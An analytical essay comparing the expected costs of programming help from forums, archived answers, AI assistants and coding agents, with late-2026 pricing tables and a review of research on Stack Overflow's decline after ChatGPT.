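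Even by the simpler formula, a model with a lower price per token can make solving a problem more expensive. Erol and colleagues calculated the average cost of solving a problem when a human expert is available as an alternative to the model. For a set of hard math competition problems, the average was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the cheapest models, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model that costs more per token. Llama-3.1-8B solved so few of the problems that the expert had to solve most of them.

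However, their formula leaves out the time a programmer spends checking the model's answers and the harm from unnoticed errors. Either can cost far more than using the model.

### An illustrative example

The values in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. An hour of the programmer's time is worth $60, and an unnoticed error costs $300, or five hours of that time. The hourly figure is close to the median pay of American software developers, which was about $64 an hour, or $133,000 a year, in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

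| | New forum question | Archived answer | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (*m*) | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Active time (*a*) | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Idle time (*i*) | 30 minutes | None | None |
| Chance the answer works (*q*) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Chance a failure goes unnoticed (*e*) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of trying something else (*F*) | $100 | $93 | $93 |
| **Expected cost (*E*)** | **$93.00** | **$40.01** | **$28.79** |

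A new forum question takes an hour of active and idle time, which costs $60. It fails 30% of the time, and a failure costs $110 on average (0.05 × $300 + 0.95 × $100). Failures therefore add $33 to the expected cost, bringing the total to $93. The $100 might be the cost of working out the answer alone.

Suppose the programmer asks an AI assistant first and posts on the forum only if that fails. The price and six minutes of work come to $6.05. The assistant fails 20% of the time, and a failure costs 0.1 × $300 + 0.9 × $93 = $113.70 on average. That adds $22.74, for a total of $28.79.

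Failures account for nearly 80% of the assistant's cost, while the 5-cent price of a question accounts for less than 0.2%. Raising the assistant's success rate by one percentage point would save $1.14, more than twenty times the price of the question.

A 70% success rate is high for the forum, since only 69% of the 2025 questions on the Ethereum site got any answer. The idle time is much harder to choose. The forum question costs $63 if the programmer does other work while waiting, but $543 if the problem blocks all work for an eight-hour day.

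The forum's *e* is lower partly because many of its failures are questions that get no answer. The 12 programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study missed 39% of the incorrect answers. If users of the AI assistant missed the same share, its expected cost would rise to about $41, still less than half the cost of a new forum question.

### When mistakes are expensive

The order reverses if an unnoticed error does enough damage. In the example, 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% of forum questions end in an unnoticed error, compared with 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of questions to the assistant. The total for programmers who start with the assistant is 2.27%, because some of them go on to the forum and miss an error there.

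Because those programmers may end up on the forum, *F* also has to vary with *L*. The two expected costs are:

- New forum question: $88.50 + 0.015*L*
- AI assistant, then forum: $21.98 + 0.0227*L*

The two costs are equal when *L* is about $8,600, and above that, posting on the forum is cheaper. Repairing the names in `customers.csv` would probably cost far less than this, but a security flaw that exposes the customers' data could cost far more.

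The threshold depends heavily on how well the programmer checks the assistant's answer. If *e* is 39% instead of 10%, the threshold falls to about $1,100.

But programmers facing a large possible loss can check the assistant's answer more carefully instead of using the forum. If *L* is $10,000, the forum costs about $239 and the assistant about $249. If another hour of testing cuts the assistant's *e* from 10% to 2%, its expected cost falls to about $153, including the cost of that hour. If a forum user also spent another hour testing, and that cut *e* from 5% to 1%, the forum's cost would fall to about $180.

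### The archived answer is the closest rival

In the example, finding, reading and testing an archived answer takes nine minutes and costs $9. The search fails 30% of the time, because there is no suitable page or the answer is wrong. A failure costs an average of 0.05 × $300 + 0.95 × $93 = $103.35, so the average total cost is $9 + 0.30 × $103.35 = $40.01.

The assistant is only about $11 cheaper. With the other values unchanged, the archive becomes cheaper once its success rate exceeds about 81%. A search for a common error message can easily exceed that rate. If such a search takes six minutes and works 90% of the time, it costs about $16.

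The archive also becomes more cost-effective than the assistant at a lower value of *L* than a new question does. With the values in the table, the thresholds are about $3,600 for the archive and $8,600 for a new question.

Using both an AI assistant and a question-and-answer site can be cheaper than using either alone. The expected cost is about $19 if the programmer asks the assistant, then searches the site's archive, and finally posts a question. It rises to about $22 if the programmer searches the archive before asking the assistant.

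These two figures are based on the assumption that the assistant and the site fail independently. In practice, when one fails, the other is often more likely to fail too, because models learned from many of the site's pages. Trying both therefore probably saves less than these figures indicate, although an assistant that can run code or read the manual depends less on those pages.

### What AI tools cost in late 2026

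AI companies charge developers by the token, with separate rates for the text a model receives (input) and the text it generates (output). The table applies these rates to a question with 2,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, which include the model's reasoning. A question with a lot of code would cost more.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example question |
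|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 7.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 7.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.1 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.1 cents |

The Fable price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The Haiku price, which applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, comes from IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), which the consultancy updated in December 2026. The GPT-6.2 prices come from two pages on a price-tracking site, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Luna's price is from OpenAI's price list.

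The top models recently became 20% cheaper per token. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Most programming questions don't need a top model. Anthropic recommends starting with the less expensive Opus 5.5 for everyday coding, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the model for everyday work.

Letting the model look things up or run code adds little to the price of one question. OpenAI charges one cent for a web search, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads, and 3 cents for 20 minutes of running code on its smallest machine. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much. Fast mode adds 7.6 cents to the price of the example question, which is worth paying if it saves a $60-an-hour programmer about five seconds.

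Many programmers pay a monthly subscription instead. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to IntuitionLabs, and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) lists Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. Anthropic also offers a free plan, but it doesn't include Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

The cost per question depends on how often the programmer uses the subscription. A $20 monthly plan costs 10 cents per question at 200 questions a month and $2 per question at ten. Additional questions cost nothing until the programmer reaches the usage limit. A programmer who earns $60 an hour makes $20 in 20 minutes, while one who earns $10 an hour needs two hours.

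### The move to usage-based billing

Flat subscriptions are harder to offer when some customers ask a few questions and others run agents all day. GitHub moved Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to usage-based billing on June 1, 2026. Before the change, users had an allowance of "premium requests" and could switch to a cheaper model when it ran out. GitHub (2026) announced that credits and spending limits would replace this system.

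One credit is worth one cent. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* lists three paid plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits | Value of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | 1,500 | $15 |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 | $70 |
| Copilot Max | $100 | 20,000 | $200 |

Some of these credits are a bonus that GitHub can change. For example, Copilot Pro includes 1,000 guaranteed credits, which match its price, and 500 bonus credits. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. Customers who run out can upgrade, buy more credits or wait until the next month. Ordinary code completion, where the tool suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, remains unlimited on paid plans.

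A quick question to a small model can use less than one credit, while a long agent session with a top model uses many more. Employers can share credits among their staff, so a few heavy users can use what the others leave. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* gives the example of 100 Copilot Business users sharing 190,000 credits.

Other companies also charge for usage. OpenAI bills by the token under some of its ChatGPT Enterprise agreements, and Anthropic requires Claude Pro subscribers to buy usage credits to use Fable.

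### Do expensive models give better answers?

Mohammed and colleagues tested 20 models on RubberDuckBench, their set of 15 questions about real projects. For the 12 models they had prices for, including the six in this table, they calculated the cost from the number of tokens used and averaged it over three trials.

| Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 69.29% | $0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.53% | $0.597 |
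| GPT-5 | 67.80% | $0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.30% | $0.021 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.01% | $0.087 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.78% | $0.003 |

Claude Opus 4 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-5 and 12 times as much as Grok 4, but scored almost the same. Google sold Gemini 2.5 Flash as a cheaper alternative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored slightly higher. Mohammed and colleagues concluded that a model's price did not correlate with its performance.

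Price was a poor guide to accuracy in this test, but "no correlation" is too strong. The 12 prices and scores on Mohammed and colleagues' leaderboard have a correlation of about 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With only 12 models, this could easily be due to chance, and it depends on two expensive models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Without them, the correlation is about −0.22, so the more expensive models tended to do slightly worse. A test with 15 questions and 12 prices is too small to show whether price and accuracy are related.

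*EuroExec* (2026) tested six models on 413 business questions and found that more expensive models generally did better, though with large exceptions. In RubberDuckBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the cheapest model with a price and had the lowest score of all 12 models. The cheapest model may therefore not be as good as the rest for programmers.

For a single question, even large price differences between models are small compared with the value of a programmer's time. Claude Opus 4 cost 57 cents more than GPT-5, which a programmer paid $60 an hour earns in 34 seconds. In the example above, Claude Opus 4 would be worth the extra cost if it raised the chance of a working answer by half a percentage point. RubberDuckBench's scores include partial credit, so they can't show whether it did.

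### Why agents can cost so much more

A chatbot may answer a question with one call to the model. A coding agent calls the model again after each file it opens or command it runs. Each call includes the conversation so far, so the model may process the same file dozens of times.

If each step adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation, the model receives 10,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the second and 200,000 at the twentieth. The total is 2.1 million input tokens over 20 steps and 8.2 million over 40, almost four times as many.

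Companies reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. With Fable 5.2, cached text costs 20 cents per million tokens instead of $8. If the agent in the 20-step example also generates 1,000 tokens at each step, the session costs about $17.60 without caching and $2.78 with it, ignoring any charge for storing the text. Even the lower figure is about 37 times the price of the example question.

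In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use by running eight models four times each on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real GitHub issues. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several messages about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. These problems required changes to a whole project, so answering a typical forum question should take fewer tokens.

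The cost is also hard to predict. The most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human experts' estimates of difficulty were only a rough guide to cost. Of the problems they expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem in the over-an-hour group. The models' own estimates weren't much better and were systematically too low.

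Spending more on the same problem didn't reliably produce a better answer. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then stopped improving. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files, which suggests that much of the extra spending was wasted.

Failed attempts tended to cost more than successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more, probably because the models couldn't detect when to stop. Customers usually pay for these tokens too, so *m* is often highest when the answer doesn't work.

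Newer models may waste fewer tokens. OpenAI reports that the GPT-6.2 models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, though this won't by itself remove the cost of repeatedly processing the same input. Programmers can also save money by describing the task carefully. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that this substantially reduced token use on some tasks, and that a cheap trial could help predict the cost of a new task.

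An agent can still be worth its price for a single problem. Suppose the $2.78 session takes six minutes of the programmer's attention, works 90% of the time and leaves 5% of failures unnoticed. If the programmer can do other work while it runs, the expected cost is about $19, compared with $28.79 for the chat assistant. The price of the session could rise to about $12 before the assistant had the lower expected cost. If the agent were no more accurate than the assistant, the extra money spent on it would be wasted.

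A month of heavy use, with 20 such agent sessions on each of 20 working days, would cost about $1,110 at Anthropic's token prices. The same number of example questions would cost about $30. At those prices, the credits in a $10 Copilot Pro plan would cover nearly 200 questions or five agent sessions. A spending limit on each session can prevent one failed attempt from using up a month's credits.

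### The unpaid time of people who answer

A forum question is free to ask, but the people who answer and review it are unpaid. Suppose one person spends 20 minutes writing an answer and two others spend five minutes each reviewing the question. If their time is also worth $60 an hour, the question takes $30 of unpaid work, which raises its total cost from $93 to $123. That $30 is an external cost because the asker has no reason to count it when choosing where to get help.

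Asking an AI assistant first saves much of this time. In the example, only 18% of people who start with the assistant go on to post a forum question, so the average person who starts there uses $5.40 of other people's time. Including that time raises the cost of asking the assistant first from $28.79 to about $34. It adds more to the cost of going straight to the forum, so the gap between the two choices grows from $64 to $89.

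The $30 may be too high, because the 20 minutes aren't entirely a loss to the person answering. They may enjoy answering, learn from it or build a reputation that helps them find work. But their time is still limited, and answering another common question about file encodings leaves less of it for problems that only they can solve.

Forums that charge money can depend on unpaid work too. When Experts Exchange went bankrupt in 2001, volunteers did most of the work of bringing it back.

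AI assistants also benefit from this work, through the answers they learned from. But asking an assistant another question takes no more of the answerers' time, and neither does reading an archived answer. If 100 later readers use an answer that took $30 worth of unpaid time, the cost comes to 30 cents per reader.

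## How far programmers have moved from forums to AI tools

The fall in new questions on Stack Overflow is the clearest sign that programmers have moved away from forums. Cornelißen retrieved the monthly counts of new questions in late October 2026 from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
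| November 2022 (ChatGPT came out on the 30th) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

In March 2014, the site received 969 questions roughly every three and a half hours. The October data includes 808 questions through the 24th, so the full month probably had a little over 1,000.

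Other counts of the peak month are almost identical. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a former contributor's blog post, gives 207,189 from a separate official data service. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported 207,204 from the Data Explorer in August 2026.

Counts for recent months vary much more. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by late October the count for that month had fallen 19% to 1,175. Both data services count only questions that still exist, and askers and moderators delete some after posting. Older months have had longer to lose questions this way, so the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the table shows.

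Deletion can't explain every difference, because some counts went up. In August, PPC Land gave 3,314 questions for December 2025 and 1,076 for June 2026, both well below the figures given in October. Neither source explains the increases. PPC Land's data show a 34% rise from June to July 2026, and Cornelißen's show a 31% fall, so month-to-month changes this year mean little. But all these counts for June to September 2026 are below 1% of the peak.

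Incomplete months also cause mistakes. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly volume at about 300 questions. PPC Land later reported 2,910 for all of January, or about 94 a day, so the 300 probably covered only the first three days.

### How much visits have fallen

Most people who use Stack Overflow never post, so the number of readers could have fallen much less than the number of questions. Willison (2019) quotes the company's figures for its whole network of 174 sites, which had more than 100 million visitors a month but only about 125,000 people writing answers.

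The best estimate of lost visits covers only the first few months after ChatGPT's release. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used daily traffic figures for 1,000 popular websites to predict what Stack Overflow's traffic would have been without ChatGPT. They based the prediction on a weighted mix of other sites whose traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's before the release. By March 2023, actual traffic was about 1 million people a day lower than predicted, a gap equal to 12% of the traffic just before the release.

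Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement, so we don't know how many people still read the site in 2026. The number has probably fallen further, partly because search engines now show AI answers above their links. PPC Land describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. That experiment covered searches in general, and the effect may differ for programming searches.

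In October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to headlines about its death by arguing that people still use its knowledge but now reach it in other ways, such as through AI assistants. This is plausible, but the statement, which Slashdot reproduced, included no visitor numbers.

### Why questions were already falling

The monthly count fell 47% between March 2014 and November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any real effect. Most of the drop came late in the period. PPC Land's annual totals stayed above 2 million from 2013 to 2017 and peaked in 2016.

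| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

One likely cause of the early decline is strict moderation. Research cited by PPC Land found that 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. In April 2018, a Stack Overflow vice president wrote that too many people found the site "hostile or elitist", according to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*. The timing fits only loosely, because moderators began closing questions faster in 2014 but the annual total didn't start falling until after 2016.

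jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, suggests another possible cause of the decline: people had already asked many of the fundamental questions on each topic. Once a good page explains how to load a Windows-1252 file, others who get that error can read it, and the site will close their questions as duplicates if they post anyway. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the site's success in answering questions.

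Programmers also had more places to ask questions. In *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, Gergely Orosz (2025) says many developers joined programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram around 2020, where asking was more relaxed. One of his readers added that young programmers often prefer video. The pandemic hid some of the move away from Stack Overflow for a while, with 182,854 new questions posted there in April 2020.

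Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributed. They also affect visits differently. A fuller archive should reduce questions but keep people coming to read, while a programmer who moves to Discord may ask and read less on the site.

### Why the fall became so much faster

These older causes don't explain the fall in questions after November 2022 well, because an archive fills up gradually and moderation had been strict for years. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year, as they did from 2020 to 2022, the site would have received about 817,000 in 2025. It received 87% fewer. Han and colleagues fitted trends to questions about 30 programming languages and also found about 80% fewer questions than expected by November 2025.

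The faster decline also coincided with the spread of AI tools. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In 2023, Stack Overflow had expected AI tools to help the site by leading to a surge of new problems and questions.

Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against attributing the whole decline after 2022 to AI, partly because volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on AI-generated posts. The strike may have driven some people away, but it began in June, about six months after the decline sped up, and ended in August. Questions fell by another 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

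The old problems probably made AI tools more attractive. A beginner whose questions kept getting closed had good reason to try an assistant that would answer all of them. The decline therefore may not divide neatly into a share due to moderation and a share due to AI.

### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

To estimate how much of the early fall ChatGPT caused, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. One method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose posts on Stack Overflow fell by 30% while posts on similar sites that ChatGPT hadn't affected fell by 10%. For every 100 earlier posts, Stack Overflow would have 70 and the other sites 90. Since 70 ÷ 90 is about 0.78, Stack Overflow would have about 22% fewer posts than if it had followed the other sites.

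Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four other sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site called Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Their model was:

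`log(weekly posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0)`

The site effect allows for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect removes anything that affected all the sites at once, such as a holiday. They estimated the remaining change, β, at −0.163, which converts from logarithms to *e*^−0.163 ≈ 0.85, a 15% fall in questions and answers combined.

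That 15% is an average over the six months after the release. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The first version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), found an average fall of 15.6% and a fall of about 25% by the end of the period. The published version puts the 25% in its summary, which can make it look as if the estimate had gone up.

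For questions alone, the published average was only 10% and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. This figure is arguably more relevant to the move to AI tools, because people asking for help post questions.

The method assumes that without ChatGPT, posting on all five sites would have continued to follow parallel trends. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked that it had done so before the release. They regard 25% as a minimum because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions, and ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. But an event that affected only Stack Overflow, such as the ban on AI-written answers described above, could make the estimate too high.

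Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several methods in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* and estimated that the number of questions fell by 14.09% on average and by 27.88% by May 2023. Burtch and colleagues compared questions on the site's 50 most popular topics with those from the same months a year earlier and also found a marked decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a decline of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

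All these estimates stop in the first half of 2023, so there is no comparable estimate of how much of the later fall was due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend theirs because users of the comparison sites soon gained access to better models, including ones available in Russia and China, and because models became much better at mathematics.

### Why Reddit didn't show the same fall

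Burtch and colleagues also studied Reddit communities for developers and found no decline. In a larger study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (September 2026) reached a similar result for advice communities in general. They counted monthly posts in 26 communities where people ask for practical advice on subjects such as law, tax and computer repair. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post photos and projects that a chatbot can't replace. To avoid seasonal differences, they compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier.

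Posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 3.4% fall to about a 14% rise, so Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that any decline was at most 3.4%.

They then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, treating each as its release date. A reliable method should give an average effect of zero across these placebo dates. For the advice communities, the average was close to zero.

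The result was very different for six communities devoted to casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Their posts fell 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, a drop that would rarely occur by chance. But the average fall at the placebo dates was also about 18%, so these communities had been shrinking at that rate for years. The drop is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT drew people away, even though it can easily answer such questions.

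The 3.4% limit may be too precise. For the advice communities, estimates at individual placebo dates, before ChatGPT existed, ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. Before looking at the results, Ibrahim and Zaki also calculated that their method could reliably detect only declines of about 14% or more.

Another possibility is that people left and AI-written posts replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by running detection software on 274,411 posts. They estimated that by 2024 and 2025, the share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. The difference would have had to be about 5.1 points for their result to be compatible with the 8.3% decline that an earlier study reported for Reddit.

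The study gives good reason to doubt the exact size of the early estimates for Stack Overflow. Different types of Reddit community diverged by up to 0.3 log points a year even without ChatGPT, which is enough to look like a 26% fall. Burtch and colleagues' estimate for questions is especially vulnerable to this problem because it uses the previous year as its comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki also note that estimates can change a lot between versions of the same study. *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), a conference version of Xue and colleagues' paper, had reported a fall of only 2.6%.

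Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' estimate is less exposed to this problem because they used other sites over the same months as a comparison. In the first version of their model, they also subtracted each site's own long-running trend and still estimated a fall of 15.6%.

A gradual decline is much too slow to explain the whole collapse in Stack Overflow's questions. If the monthly number had fallen by 26% a year from November 2022, it would still have been about 35,000 in September 2026, instead of 969.

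The Reddit communities are also quite different from Stack Overflow. Only three of the 26 are plainly about programming: r/AskProgramming, r/learnprogramming and r/learnpython. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter rules may lead people to take borderline questions to a model instead. Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's stronger social ties protected its developer communities, since ChatGPT is a poor replacement for people you like talking to. This is plausible, but they compared only two sites, which differ in many other ways.

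### Which questions disappeared

If programmers are replacing Stack Overflow with AI tools, the questions that AI answers best should disappear first. Han and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, tested this with Stack Overflow questions from November 2020 to November 2025. They used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later |
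|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | About 15% | 53.8% |

These are shares, so the growth of the advanced group doesn't mean that the number of advanced questions rose. If the whole site had the same mix as Python, applying these shares to its monthly counts suggests that basic questions fell from about 36,600 in November 2022 to 280 in December 2025. Advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,400 to 2,200, a drop of about 86%.

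The AI model's labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Four human raters labeled 324 questions, and Han and colleagues checked the model only against the 124 on which all four agreed. The model may be less accurate on questions that people find harder to classify. A separate measure, the number of branches and loops in the code askers posted, also rose, but only about 5% above its earlier trend across 13 languages.

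Han and colleagues conclude that easy questions disappeared mainly in subjects with plenty of existing material. Among questions with popular tags, the change in trend after ChatGPT's release reduced the share of basic questions by a further 0.13 percentage points a week. For rare tags, the figure was 0.11 points and not statistically significant. But the two estimates are very close, and the one for rare tags is much noisier because they account for only about 0.2% of all tags on questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rare subjects kept their easy questions.

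Comparisons between programming languages provide stronger evidence. Across 30 languages, Han and colleagues found that those with more questions before ChatGPT tended to have steeper declines afterward. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured popularity by the number of GitHub projects, with Python and JavaScript among the languages with the largest declines. Burtch and colleagues found larger declines for self-contained coding topics, such as Python and pandas, than for topics such as Amazon Web Services, where the answer often depends on a company's own setup. We would expect these results if programmers switched first where models had the most training data.

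Easy questions about popular topics could also disappear first because a site's archive already answers them. To check whether the shift began earlier, Han and colleagues repeated their analysis of popular and rare topics for 2019 to 2022. They found no similar shift, so AI is the more likely explanation for most of the later change.

New technology prompted some new questions. The share of Python questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew almost nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150%, but this increase was far too small to replace the questions that disappeared.

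Researchers disagree about whether Stack Overflow lost mainly bad questions. Xue and colleagues found that simpler and lower-quality questions were more likely to disappear, and that the remaining questions improved, perhaps because ChatGPT saved askers time. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the votes that posts received. Votes may not reveal a change in difficulty, because readers can upvote easy questions they like.

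Studies also disagree about which users stopped asking questions. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts posting questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time posters fell by only about 8%, while posts by users with one to 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth. The findings may differ partly because the first study measured account age and the second measured earlier posts, and an old account may never have posted. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also counted both questions and answers.

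Whether people ask fewer questions also seems to depend on how they had used the site. Kim and colleagues found that over the first year, users who had mostly asked questions asked fewer, while those who had mostly answered kept asking at about the same rate. The second group increasingly asked about new and emerging topics, where a model is less likely to give a correct answer.

### Where programmers now look for answers

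Programmers still search online as well as asking AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents said they search online for answers and 70% said they ask an AI. But a search no longer necessarily leads to a forum page, because the search engine may show an AI answer first. Stack Overflow says that searches used to bring people to its questions and that AI summaries don't.

In the same survey, 64% said they were visiting Stack Overflow less for simple questions. This fits the site's own posts, where basic questions fell the most. For these questions, AI is mainly a substitute for the forum.

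For the 16% who were visiting the site more to check the sources of AI answers, AI tools and the site are complements. That share was lower than the year before. The survey doesn't show how often these people visit, so we can't tell from it how much of the lost traffic they replace.

Programmers also use sources other than forums and AI tools. For specific answers, 72% of respondents said they turn to the people they work with, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation. A programmer who stops posting on Stack Overflow may be asking a colleague or reading the documentation instead, perhaps with an AI assistant's help.

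The 2026 survey had 30,903 responses, but it probably understates the move away from Stack Overflow because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had the same problem with the 2023 survey, in which about 75% of respondents had contributed to the site at least once. Among otherwise similar respondents, ChatGPT users were only 2.7% less likely to contribute every week, but anyone who had already given up on the site was probably missing from the data.

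## What happens to the public store of answers

A programmer who asks an AI assistant instead of a forum leaves no page for later programmers to find. How much they lose depends on how many of them would have used the page.

Most of a page's value comes from helping people who never post. In *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams* (Joel on Software), Spolsky describes meeting people who used Stack Overflow every day but had never needed to ask a question, because somebody else had already asked it. The same pages also help train AI models. A private chat with an AI assistant usually helps one person, although the company that runs the assistant may learn from it too.

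### When the cheaper choice costs the group more

Suppose a new version of pandas causes an error that nobody has written about, and 101 programmers run into it one after another. As in the cost example above, an hour is worth $60 and working out the answer alone costs $100. Posting on the forum costs the first programmer $93 on average and takes unpaid time worth $30 from other people. Asking an AI assistant, then working alone if it fails, costs about $30.

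A forum post has a 70% chance of getting a working answer. Suppose that when it does, later programmers find the page and read it in six minutes, and it solves the problem for 90% of them. The average cost to each is then $17. If the post gets no working answer, they ask the assistant, which costs each of them $30.

| | Everyone asks the assistant | The first programmer posts |
|---|---|---|
| First programmer | $30 | $93 |
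| Unpaid answerers and reviewers | $0 | $30 |
| 100 later programmers | $3,005 | $2,092 |
| **Total** | **$3,035** | **$2,215** |

The first programmer saves $63 by asking the assistant instead of posting, but the group as a whole pays $820 more. Posting costs the first programmer and the volunteers a combined $93 more than asking the assistant, but saves each later programmer about $9 on average. The group therefore gains from the post if at least 11 other people later have the same problem.

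Even an obscure page might reach that number. The least-viewed questions in Kabir and colleagues' sample averaged 42 views, so a typical one would reach it if about a quarter of its views came from people with the same problem.

But the page also has to be better than the assistant's answer without it. If the assistant solved this problem more than about 91% of the time, asking it would cost less than $17, and the page would not save anyone money. The most-read pages tend to cover common problems, which AI answers best.

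The example also holds only if nobody else publishes the solution. If the pandas developers explain the error in their release notes, later programmers can get most of the benefit without a forum question. The external cost is therefore largest for a new problem that many people will have, that models get wrong and that the manual doesn't cover. It is close to zero for another question about a common encoding error.

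An AI assistant that finds an answer on a forum can pass it on to people who never visit the site, but this creates a problem for the forum. *Good Question!* (2026), a paper on feedback and contributions to online communities, cites what Dario Taraborelli called the "paradox of reuse" in 2015: the more useful a site's content is elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that writes it.

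### Who still writes answers

Kim and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, compared Stack Overflow users' activity in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They studied the producers described above and "consumers", who had at least ten posts, 80% or more of them questions.

When ChatGPT came out, consumers began posting an average of about 0.18 more answers each per week, and producers about 0.22 fewer. The share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell immediately by 2 percentage points and then kept falling, while the accepted share of producers' answers rose by about 2 points.

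Consumers' answers also became more like GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, while producers' answers barely changed. Some consumers were probably using ChatGPT despite the site's ban, and its mistakes may explain why askers accepted fewer of their answers. Similar wording doesn't prove that they used ChatGPT, as Kim and colleagues point out, because people explaining the same standard fix often use the same technical terms.

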